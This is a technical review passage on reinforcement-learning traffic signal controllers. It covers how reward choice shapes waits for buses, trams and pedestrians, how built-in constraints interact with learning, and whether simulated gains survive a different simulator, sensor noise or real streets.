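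In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the reward by training controllers with 12 different rewards for a four-armed junction in Greater Manchester, keeping the network design, inputs and constraints the same. They calibrated the SUMO model with 3.5 months of sensor data. An emulated signal controller enforced minimum greens, clearance times and the permitted transitions, so the policy chose only between serving the main road and the side roads. Once a green had reached its minimum, the policy could extend it by 0.6 seconds at a time.

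The table shows average waiting times in seconds for some of the rewards and for two simple baselines. The high demand is slightly more than the junction can serve.

| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles/h | 2,117 vehicles/h | 2,400 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
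| Change in stopped time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Actuated control | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |
| Longest queue first | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |

Rewarding the controller for less stopped time led to longer waits than rewarding it for speed, even though it was evaluated on waiting time. Schumacher and colleagues found the same pattern with CO2. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speed works better because it describes traffic at one moment, which suits the learning method, and because it also penalises slow creeping in a queue. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, so the small differences between the top rewards are uncertain. Rewarding throughput clearly failed, since even its best run was far worse than actuated control.

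That failure may have occurred because the learning algorithm discounts rewards per decision instead of per second. Extending a green takes 0.6 seconds, in which about 0.3 cars leave each lane. Changing phase might take 12 seconds, including 7 seconds of minimum green in which about 3.5 cars can leave each lane. A change would then earn more than ten times as much reward per decision. With the discount factor of 0.8 used here, a reward ten decisions later counts for only about a tenth of its value. Together, these effects would favor constant switching even though it wastes capacity. If this happened, the minimum green, which was meant as a safety rule, also distorted what the controller learned.

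Compared with the longest-queue rule, which involves no learning, the best learned controller reduced waiting by only 3% at low demand but by a third at high demand. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues watched this controller in the simulator and saw it balance serving a large queue against the time lost in changing phase. The reward didn't include lost time, and the constraints set only a minimum for each green, so this behavior is a much better candidate for a learned principle than MPLight's use of pressure. However, the evidence is a visual impression. A proper test would be to retrain the controller with longer clearance times and measure whether its greens also get longer.

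The junction's pedestrian phase was left out of this comparison, so it gives no information about modal balance.

### A bus against ten cars

Person-weighted delay multiplies the time each vehicle loses by the number of people in it. Suppose a bus with 40 people waits at a red light on one road, and 10 cars with an average of 1.3 people each wait at a red light on another. Serving the bus takes 10 seconds including the phase change, and serving the cars takes 25. Whichever group goes second waits for the other to finish.

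| Order | Extra vehicle delay | Extra person delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bus first | 10 cars × 10 s = 100 | 13 people × 10 s = 130 |
| Cars first | 1 bus × 25 s = 25 | 40 people × 25 s = 1,000 |

A controller that minimises vehicle delay serves the cars first, but it would serve the bus first if delay were weighted by the number of people in each vehicle. Because the designer chooses that weighting, giving way to the bus isn't evidence that the controller learned to prioritise public transport on its own.

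A bus with fewer passengers makes a better test of learning. With *b* people on board, the bus should go first if 25*b* exceeds 130, so it needs at least 6 people. A rule that only compares the numbers of people waiting puts the bus first only if it carries at least 14, because there are 13 people in the cars. If the bus carries 10, this rule serves the cars first, while a policy that has learned that the bus clears faster serves the bus first. The weights are the same in both cases, so the different choice must come from what the policy has learned about consequences.

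The break-even point also depends on assumed occupancy. In the STDSH-MARL simulations, cars carry 1 to 5 people with equal probability, for an average of 3. Ten such cars hold 30 people on average, so the bus would need more than 12 passengers to go first.

### Who waited in Melbourne?

MA2B-DDQN's reward is minus the number of delayed people, counting pedestrians equally with people in cars and buses. Zhang and colleagues ran each of seven scenarios with 20 random seeds. The table covers the six scenarios that included pedestrians. Each cell gives, in seconds, the average delay per vehicle and then the average wait per pedestrian. CMRM is another learned controller, based on PPO.

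| Scenario | Fixed-time | CMRM | MA2B-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 166 / 317 | 156 / 46 | 98 / 77 |
| Rush hour | 311 / 304 | 238 / 57 | 134 / 72 |
| Morning school traffic | 212 / 205 | 207 / 56 | 111 / 78 |
| Afternoon school traffic | 257 / 349 | 166 / 56 | 79 / 86 |
| Near saturation | 335 / 272 | 253 / 44 | 192 / 63 |
| Moderate, then heavy | 437 / 252 | 299 / 48 | 197 / 56 |

MA2B-DDQN had the lowest total delay per person in every scenario, but pedestrians always waited longer than under CMRM. Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer waits to the much larger number of people in vehicles. The reward counts everyone equally, so it favours a change that saves 100 drivers a few seconds each, even if it delays 10 pedestrians by somewhat more each.

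Better optimisation made pedestrians wait longer in Zhang and colleagues' tests of MA2B-DDQN. This controller divides each decision into a shared choice of duration and separate choices for each intersection. Off-peak, removing this division raised total delay but cut the average pedestrian wait from 77 seconds to 51. Total delay also rose and pedestrian waits also fell in the two other scenarios where they made this comparison.

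The reward doesn't fully determine the balance between pedestrians and vehicles either. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, from 0.0001 to 0.001 only reduced average delay per person from 87.0 to 85.3 seconds. But it cut the average pedestrian wait from 77 to 49 seconds, while vehicle delay rose by only about 2 seconds. Two controllers with the same reward and nearly the same score can therefore treat pedestrians very differently, so it would be a mistake to read the balance in any one trained policy as a principle it learned.

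### Trams gain, buses lose

STDSH-MARL also counts delayed people equally, but its reward covers only those in cars, buses and trams. Its corridor has a tram line with three stops. These are the results for the afternoon school scenario, with average waits in seconds and the average number of people standing still in vehicles at any moment:

| Controller | People standing still | Bus wait | Tram wait |
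|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 1,525 | 368 | 138 |
| Actuated | 1,633 | 365 | 166 |
| Max-pressure | 1,272 | 356 | 388 |
| CMRM | 857 | 267 | 140 |
| STDSH-MARL | 855 | 437 | 110 |

Compared with fixed timings, STDSH-MARL cut the tram wait by 28 seconds but lengthened the bus wait by 69 seconds. Buses also waited longer with it than under actuated or max-pressure control. In all five scenarios, tram waits were 15% to 29% shorter than under fixed timings, but bus waits were longer in two and slightly shorter in three.

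Even weighted by passengers, this isn't a clear gain for public transport. At the simulation's average occupancies, the 50 people on a tram save about 1,400 person-seconds, while the 32.5 people on a bus lose about 2,240. Public transport passengers as a group save time only if there are more than about 1.6 trams for every bus. Much of the reduction in the number of people standing still probably comes from car occupants, who also benefit from shorter queues.

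CMRM and STDSH-MARL differ by only 0.2% in the number of people standing still, but buses waited 170 seconds longer under STDSH-MARL. A low total therefore doesn't show that a controller balances transport modes, even when every person counts equally. A city that wants shorter tram waits without worse bus service has to penalize worse bus service in the objective or rule it out with a constraint.

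Another reason for caution is that STDSH-MARL counts a vehicle as delayed only when it moves slower than 0.02 kilometres per hour, or 20 metres an hour. A bus creeping forward in a queue therefore adds nothing to the penalty while it moves. Zhang and colleagues also used a single random seed for every run, so the policy may have fitted one sequence of arrivals. They report a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹²⁵ that the advantage over CMRM in the off-peak scenario is due to chance. That figure appears to treat each second of a run as a separate observation, although the queue changes little from one second to the next. Several runs with new seeds would be better evidence.

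### Long waits in the reward

*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a penalty for neglecting road users into its reward. DeCoR chooses both the positions of pedestrian crossings and the signal timings along 750 metres of a US university campus, simulated in SUMO. The basic penalty at each location multiplies the longest individual wait by the number of people or vehicles waiting, so one pedestrian who has waited 60 seconds counts as much as ten cars whose longest wait is 6 seconds. The full version applies an exponential function to each product, which makes the penalty grow steeply as waits get longer.

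With the crossings fixed, Poudel and colleagues compared controllers trained on the basic and exponential versions. The exponential one reduced the longest wait by 32% for vehicles and 18% for pedestrians, and total waiting by 55% and 15%. A DeCoR controller that avoids leaving someone waiting too long at a red light is therefore doing what it was rewarded for, but the improvement in total waiting suggests that avoiding long waits need not conflict with efficiency.

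On the new layout, average waits were as follows:

| Control | Pedestrian wait | Vehicle wait |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoR | 1.3 s | 9.9 s |
| Fixed-time | 6.0 s | 28.4 s |
| No signals at the mid-block crossings | 1.5 s | 30.4 s |

Pedestrians and drivers both did better under DeCoR than under fixed timings, but their needs are easy to balance on this street, which carries 2,223 pedestrians an hour and only 202 vehicles, or about one vehicle every 18 seconds. Crossing placement, rather than signal control, also cut the time pedestrians took to reach their nearest mid-block crossing from 90 seconds to 73, because DeCoR had put the crossings closer to their routes.

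Poudel and colleagues also report no conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles. This result is largely built in, because the two groups can never have green together at the mid-block crossings and the simulation doesn't model people who ignore signals.

In one experiment, they added a fifth crossing to the four that DeCoR had chosen and tested two controllers without retraining. The first had trained while the layout kept changing, and the second had trained only on the final layout. On average, pedestrians waited 1.4 seconds with the first controller and 55 with the second, and vehicles waited 13 and 163 seconds. The controllers shared the same reward and constraints, so the difference came from what they had learned in training. However, the second controller had probably never operated a fifth crossing, in which case its output for that crossing was untrained. Moving one of the four familiar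 crossings would be a fairer test of whether it had learned a general rule.

### Should designers build the principles in?

Engineers who deploy signals on streets have strong reasons to prefer hard constraints. A mask enforces a minimum green in every state, including those that no tester thought of, while a policy that passes 60 tests could still fail in a few per cent of similar situations. A table of clearance times is also easier to check than a neural network, since an engineer can read through it in minutes. Some rules can't be learned from the usual simulators, because breaking them there causes no crashes.

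Constraints make the policy harder to judge, since a controller can look competent in any situation they cover. They can also keep the policy from learning. If a filter blocks every green into a full road throughout training, the resulting jam never occurs, and the policy doesn't learn to avoid it. If the detector on the exit road later fails and reports an empty road, the filter no longer blocks those greens, and the policy has learned nothing about spillback. Without the filter, it might have learned to end a green when the waiting queue fails to move.

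For spillback, designers can get most of both advantages by training the controller without the filter and adding the filter before the controller goes into service. The policy then learns from the jams it causes, if the simulator models them realistically, and the filter still catches its mistakes. The number of choices the filter overrules also becomes more informative, because the policy received feedback on those choices in training. This doesn't work for minimum greens or clearance intervals, whose main benefit is safety, so those should stay built in.

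## Does the advantage survive a different simulator or a real street?

Researchers usually measure a learned controller's lead over a conventional signal in simulated traffic. The easiest way to find out how much of that lead depends on the simulator is to change one feature at a time and run both controllers again. In SUMO, researchers can turn off teleporting, include unfinished trips in the average, make drivers start a moment after the light turns green, or make the detectors miss some cars.

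Suppose average delay is 50 seconds under a learned controller and 60 under an actuated controller. Adding a start-up delay to the simulator raises these figures to 80 and 65, so the learned controller goes from 10 seconds better to 15 seconds worse. Slower starts delay everyone, so the actuated controller is needed as a baseline. Its 5 extra seconds are a rough estimate of how much delay the change adds under any reasonable signal. The learned controller's delay rose by 30 seconds, so about 25 of those come from the way it was using the original simulator.

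This shows that the learned controller depends on instant starts, but not that it was exploiting them. It may have learned to end each green as soon as the simulated queue clears. With slower starts, the last two cars would miss the green in every cycle, and a few more seconds of green would fix that. Alternatively, its whole lead may have come from very frequent phase changes, which help only if drivers start instantly.

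Retraining helps to tell these apart. The researchers train new copies with the start-up delay, re-optimise the actuated timings too, and run the new copies in both versions of the simulator. These are two invented outcomes, in seconds of delay:

| Controller | Instant starts | Start-up delay |
|---|---|---|
| Actuated | 60 | 65 |
| Learned, original | 50 | 80 |
| Retrained, first outcome | 51 | 55 |
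| Retrained, second outcome | 59 | 66 |

In the first outcome, the retrained controller does well in both versions. The original controller gained only 1 second from fitting the instant starts in the version it was trained on and lost 25 seconds in the other, which is ordinary overfitting. In the second outcome, 9 seconds of the original 10-second lead came from behaviour that helps only when drivers start instantly, so exploitation is the better explanation. Training can also fail for unrelated reasons, so researchers should retrain several copies and check the signal records to see whether the frequent phase changes have gone.

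The comparison is harder to interpret for noisy detectors, because a controller retrained on unreliable counts may lose its lead simply from having less information, even if it never exploited the simulator. Unfinished trips are the simplest case. If the lead disappears when they are counted, it came only from leaving them out.

### CityFlow against SUMO

Replacing the whole simulator changes many features at once. CityFlow's developers compared its average travel times with SUMO's, but a controller learns from the queues it observes every few seconds, and two simulators can produce similar average travel times with queues in different places.

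Chen, Carley and colleagues therefore compared the two simulators in more detail in *Purpose in the Machine* (2023). They gave both the same roads, vehicles, routes and fixed-time signals, then varied the car-following model, the type of driver (from "aggressive young" to "courteous old") and the gap drivers need to change lanes. One experiment used two invented 16-intersection grids, one of them congested. The other used a single intersection in Ingolstadt and the seven-signal corridor that contains it. Each experiment tested 300 combinations of settings, with nine runs of each.

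They used two measures. The root mean squared error is the typical size of the difference for individual vehicles or lanes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares how vehicles are distributed over the network:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the two distributions. The divergence is 0 if they are identical, and 0.51 if one simulator splits its cars evenly between two lanes and the other splits them 90 to 10.

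All the measures were significantly greater than zero, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the simulators aren't equivalent. This is a weak test, because neither measure can be negative and two SUMO runs with different random numbers would also differ a little. The sizes of the measures are more informative. For travel time, the estimated error was about 830 on the uncongested grid and 1,720 on the congested one, and about 900 at the single Ingolstadt intersection and 2,160 on the corridor. If these are seconds per vehicle, small differences in acceleration can't explain them, since a trip through that corridor can take little more than a minute. More likely, traffic jammed in one simulator and kept moving in the other.

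The default car-following model doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Chen and colleagues put SUMO's default model into CityFlow, the results generally didn't change significantly. Other differences between the simulators remained. For example, CityFlow's drivers change lanes only to follow their route, while SUMO's also change lanes to overtake.

This comparison shows that a policy trained in CityFlow would probably encounter different queues in SUMO, particularly in heavy traffic. It included no learned controllers, so it doesn't show that they would lose their advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest training first in CityFlow, because it is fast, and then continuing in SUMO. They also warn that a more detailed simulator won't necessarily produce a better controller.

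### When the road layout becomes realistic

A learned controller's advantage can disappear even within the same simulator. Ault and Sharon first checked their versions of two leading designs, MPLight and FMA2C, on invented 16-intersection grids like those in the original papers. MPLight had 11% less delay than max-pressure control, close to the 13% improvement its designers had reported. FMA2C beat the greedy rule by 20% and IDQN by 44%.

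They then trained the same designs on road networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt, with calibrated demand. IPPO is a version of IDQN's network trained with PPO. The table gives average delay in seconds:

| Network | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, one signal | 26 | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Cologne corridor | 24 | 22 | 84 | 25 |
| Cologne region | 22 | 21 | 60 | 33 |
| Ingolstadt, one signal | 21 | 20 | 28 | 25 |
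| Ingolstadt corridor | 31 | 31 | 48 | 49 |
| Ingolstadt region | 60 | 68 | 78 | 90 |

IDQN now had less delay than both MPLight and FMA2C on every network. The figures come from each design's best training episode, which hides some failures. In the Ingolstadt region, MPLight's delay reached 78 seconds in episode 64 but had risen above 200 seconds by the end of training.

Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight struggles because all its signals share one neural network, which works when intersections are alike, as on a grid, but real intersections differ. If they are right, MPLight's lead came from the uniform layout of the test roads, not from a quirk in how SUMO moves cars. The controllers also differ in what they detect, and giving them more measurements generally made coordination worse.

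One reason for caution is that IDQN's network was Ault's own earlier design, and nobody tuned any of the settings to the new roads. Another is that the comparison ranks learned controllers only against each other, so it doesn't show whether the winner beats an ordinary signal. When Nguyen and colleagues later ran the Cologne corridor without incidents, fixed timings gave shorter travel times than both IDQN and FMA2C.

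### Cameras instead of exact counts

Azfar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning*, tested how signal controllers perform without exact vehicle counts. They trained the controllers in SUMO, then linked SUMO to CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic 3D graphics. In CARLA, they mounted 43 virtual cameras on the traffic-light poles of a small town with 12 signals. The image-recognition program YOLO counted the vehicles in each picture, and the controllers relied on those counts.

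Across the network, the count was off by an average of 2.2 cars with an older version of the program, YOLOv5, and 1.7 with the newer YOLOv8. The most common mistake was to include cars that were driving away from the signal. The table gives average waiting times in heavy traffic, in seconds, for controllers trained with four different rewards:

| Reward in training | Exact counts | YOLOv8 | YOLOv5 |
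|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 36 | 41 | 78 |
| Waiting time | 42 | 190 | 286 |
| Pressure | 108 | 270 | 287 |
| Queue length | 400 | 230 | 184 |

The average wait was 93 seconds under actuated control and 321 seconds under fixed timings. With exact counts, the controller trained on speed and the one trained on waiting time did about equally well, and both beat actuated control. Small counting errors made waits almost seven times as long under one of these two controllers and only twice as long under the other.

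Part of this fragility comes from the controllers storing Q-values in a table. Miscounting by one car leads to a different row, which may hold a poor estimate or none at all. A neural network would usually treat 7 cars and 8 cars alike.

Azfar and colleagues tested actuated control only with exact counts, so the table can't show whether noise removes the learned controllers' lead. Even with exact counts in actuated control's favour, the controller trained on speed had shorter waits with either camera program. Its average trip took 290 seconds with YOLOv8 and 354 with YOLOv5, compared with 308 under actuated control. The YOLOv5 trips took longer because cars stopped less but drove more slowly.

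The controller trained on queue length performed worse as its counts became more accurate. Azfar and colleagues found that, in the simulation, traffic had backed up onto the highway, beyond the short lane that the signal observed. That lane stayed full whatever the signal did, so the controller never learned that giving the lane a green was worthwhile. Counting errors helped by sending the controller to other rows of its table, where it sometimes changed phase. A hand-written rule may also have helped by forcing a change if the controller met an unknown state and stayed in one phase for over 60 seconds.

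This is the hidden-queue problem described earlier, observed in a trained controller. Strictly speaking, it is a misspecified reward and not a simulator artifact, because a real signal that counted only the cars on that short lane would make the same mistake. It also shows why the one-feature test should be paired with a check of the controller's behaviour, since a controller that improves when its detectors get worse passes the test for noise only because its policy was already bad.

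### From SUMO to Vissim

*Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2023) used a second simulator in place of a real street. The researchers trained controllers on a SUMO model of an intersection in Lemgo, Germany, and tested them on a Vissim model of the same intersection. The SUMO model took its road geometry from OpenStreetMap, while the Vissim model followed satellite images more closely. Simulated drivers also followed different rules in the two models. The test added detector errors at levels excluded from training.

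One controller trained with PPO in an unchanging simulation. A second trained with domain randomisation, which gives the simulator new settings in every episode. If μ stands for the settings and *M* for the range they come from, training looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim M}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

In words, it maximizes the average score over all the simulated worlds. The hope is that the real street will behave like another of these worlds. Müller and Sabatelli varied the car-following model, acceleration, vehicle length and several driving habits. They also scaled traffic volume between 85% and 118% and let detectors miss up to 6% of vehicles.

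The third controller used meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly. Their method, MAML, starts from network weights θ and takes a learning step in each simulated world *i*:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the policy performs, and α sets the size of the step. MAML then adjusts θ so that the losses *after* these steps are as small as possible. Suppose the best gap for ending a green is 2 seconds with quick drivers and 6 with slow ones. Domain randomisation would settle on about 4 and stay there. MAML might also start at 4 but move to 3 or 5 after a little training on the new street.

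The table gives averages over three levels of detector error. The vehicle column is based on the longest wait in each lane.

| Training | Queue | Vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO only | 13.7 m | 206 s | 3.5 s |
| Domain randomisation | 10.0 m | 137 s | 3.4 s |
| MAML | 9.4 m | 98 s | 4.9 s |
| MAML after 5 practice hours | 9.5 m | 101 s | 4.7 s |

Domain randomisation cut vehicle waits by a third and left pedestrian waits about the same. But the ordinary controller was tested in a new simulator and with detector errors it hadn't trained on, while the randomised one had trained with such errors. A test in Vissim with perfect detectors would show how much of the gain comes from handling different driver behaviour.

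MAML's better result doesn't seem to come from adapting, since further training in Vissim made it slightly worse on average. Müller and Sabatelli suggest that detector errors also corrupted the reward used in that training. MAML had originally trained on half-hour episodes with random starting times because it failed to learn from full hours, and this difference may also have affected the result. It made pedestrians wait about 40% longer under the same reward, though the increase was less than 2 seconds.

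The experiment didn't include a conventional signal, so it can't show whether any of the three controllers would keep a lead over one. Training in Vissim was too slow, so the experiment also lacked a controller trained there, which would have shown how good a result was possible.

Domain randomisation can only protect against a policy exploiting the simulator features it varies. If all the simulated worlds teleport stuck cars after 300 seconds, a policy that benefits from teleporting does so in all of them. Researchers who suspect that a feature is producing an artifact should therefore randomise it too, for instance by drawing a new teleport limit for each episode.

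### Correcting the simulator with data from the street

Grounded action transformation uses recordings from the real road to make the simulator behave more like it. It needs two models. The first learns from street data and predicts the next traffic state *ŝ* after action *a* in state *s*. The second learns from simulator data and works out which action would produce that same state in the simulator:

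$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{a}_t = h(s_t, \hat{s}_{t+1})$$

During training, the policy outputs *a*, but the simulator carries out *â*, so the policy learns from an outcome closer to what *a* would have caused on the street.

The correction is rather coarse for signals, because the method can swap one phase for another but can't make the simulated cars slower. Suppose 10 cars are waiting, and a green clears 5 of them in the simulator but only 3 on a snowy street. The first model predicts that 7 cars will remain. The second then has to find a phase that leaves 7 cars in the simulator, but a green leaves 5 and a red leaves 10.

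*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several signals. Its version, JL-GAT, also gives both models the traffic and phases at neighbouring intersections. Each correction assumes that the neighbours will do what they intended, so it becomes wrong if they are corrected at the same moment. JL-GAT therefore corrects only some of the signals at a time, in a fixed pattern or at random.

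Turnau and colleagues used CityFlow as the simulator and SUMO as a stand-in for the real world. To imitate bad weather, they lowered the acceleration of SUMO's cars from 2 m/s² to 0.75 for rain and 0.5 for snow, weakened the brakes and added a start-up delay of up to half a second. The table gives average travel times in seconds. "Direct transfer" means the controller trained in CityFlow ran in SUMO unchanged, and the last column is for random correction.

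| Signals and weather | In CityFlow | Direct transfer | JL-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 signals, rain | 121 | 310 | 263 |
| 3 signals, snow | 121 | 473 | 456 |
| 16 signals, rain | 327 | 486 | 467 |
| 16 signals, snow | 327 | 593 | 566 |

JL-GAT closed between 5% and 25% of the gap. However, much of that gap comes from the weather rather than the controller. A car accelerating to 40 kilometres per hour loses about 3 seconds at the normal rate and 11 in the simulated snow, so travel times would be longer there even with an ideal signal. Testing fixed-time control in the same snow would have given a better estimate of how much the weather adds to travel times.

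The comparison also favours JL-GAT. Turnau and colleagues picked its best training round by travel time in SUMO, but picked the direct-transfer policies by travel time in CityFlow. A city couldn't choose that way without testing every version on its streets. The improvement with three signals in rain is large enough to probably be real, but this selection may account for much of the smaller improvements.

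### Changing only the phase rules

*Sim2Signal* (2026), a collection of benchmarks for such transfers, includes something close to a one-feature test. It changes the rules about which phase may follow which. Cyclic rules impose a fixed order, and flexible rules allow any. American controllers commonly use a barrier, which means that they finish serving one road before they start on the other, and left turns can come first or last. These are average travel times in seconds at a single intersection:

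| Phase rules | Direct transfer | Domain randomisation | Grounded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 198 | 195 | 195 |
| Flexible | 159 | 160 | 159 |
| Barrier, left turns first | 187 | 168 | 172 |
| Barrier, left turns last | 1,007 | 164 | 162 |

In the last row, the unadapted controller let only 925 vehicles through per run, about half as many as the adapted ones. It ran without a shield to replace forbidden choices, so it may have kept requesting phases that the rules no longer allowed. Each figure is an average over five saved versions of the controller, so a few total failures could also explain the low number.

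This looks like the first outcome in the invented example. Controllers adapted to the new rules do almost as well as they do under flexible rules, so the intersection still has enough capacity, and free phase choice had given no great advantage. The unadapted controller had overfitted to its old rules. It hadn't exploited anything, but that hardly matters for deployment, because a city that used it would get a traffic jam anyway.

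### A street in a laboratory

All these experiments use another simulator in place of a real street. *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes LibSignal++, a 14-by-14-foot scale model of a real urban road with cameras and actual traffic-signal controllers. An indoor positioning system tracks each model vehicle, so researchers can compare what the cameras report with where the vehicles are. They can also disturb the sensors automatically and rearrange the road by hand.

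Such a model is well suited to finding problems with detection and signal hardware. No software moves stuck vehicles out of the way, so gridlock stays until someone clears it. But the model is too small for long queues. At an assumed scale of 1 to 24, 14 feet represents about 100 metres, enough for 13 cars in a lane. The vehicles also have no human drivers who might hesitate, get impatient or run a red light, so slow starts and risky behaviour are still assumptions.

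### Field trials

In their 2022 review, *The Real Deal*, Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning. Müller and Sabatelli repeated this a year later. The claim now appears out of date, although there is little published evidence from real streets.

The clearest counterexample is *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a fairly small language model, with 3 billion parameters, trained to control signals. It learned from expert guidance and by reinforcement in a simulated traffic environment, and it can run on the kind of chip found in phones. By its developers' own figures, it manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day and has shortened average queues by over 5%. With a gain this small, it matters a great deal what controlled the signals before and whether traffic was the same in both periods.

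The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports a larger figure from a pilot at one busy intersection. Time spent in traffic fell by about 30% after the city introduced an AI-based controller, which cost 30 cents an hour. The controller could be a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but it could also be a program that predicts arrivals and calculates the best timing, so the pilot may not be a test of learned control.

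A change after installation is weak evidence that the new controller caused it, because traffic may have changed too. In the Greater Manchester simulations by Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, a 12% drop in traffic cut average waiting time under actuated control by almost half. If the previous timings in San Anselmo were old, ordinary retiming might have achieved part of the gain.

The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports that a deep reinforcement learning controller reduced total time spent in simulated traffic by up to 19%, compared with the city's own signal plan for Sheppard Avenue. The figure is easy to mistake for a field result because the baseline is a real city's plan.

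Kwesiga and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that several problems hinder deployment, including the weak baselines and simplified phase designs that don't match the barrier structure of real American controllers. The results from *Sim2Signal* suggest that this mismatch can be a serious obstacle.

A more convincing trial would alternate daily between the learned controller and well-tuned actuated control for several weeks, using the same detectors, so that both ran under similar weather, roadworks and demand. Separate cameras should measure queues and waiting times, since a controller's own detectors can miss the drivers it serves worst. An advantage on a real street couldn't come from simulator quirks such as teleporting vehicles or instant starts, but it could still come from longer waits on a side street or for pedestrians. The trial should therefore also record the longest wait on every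 approach and crossing.
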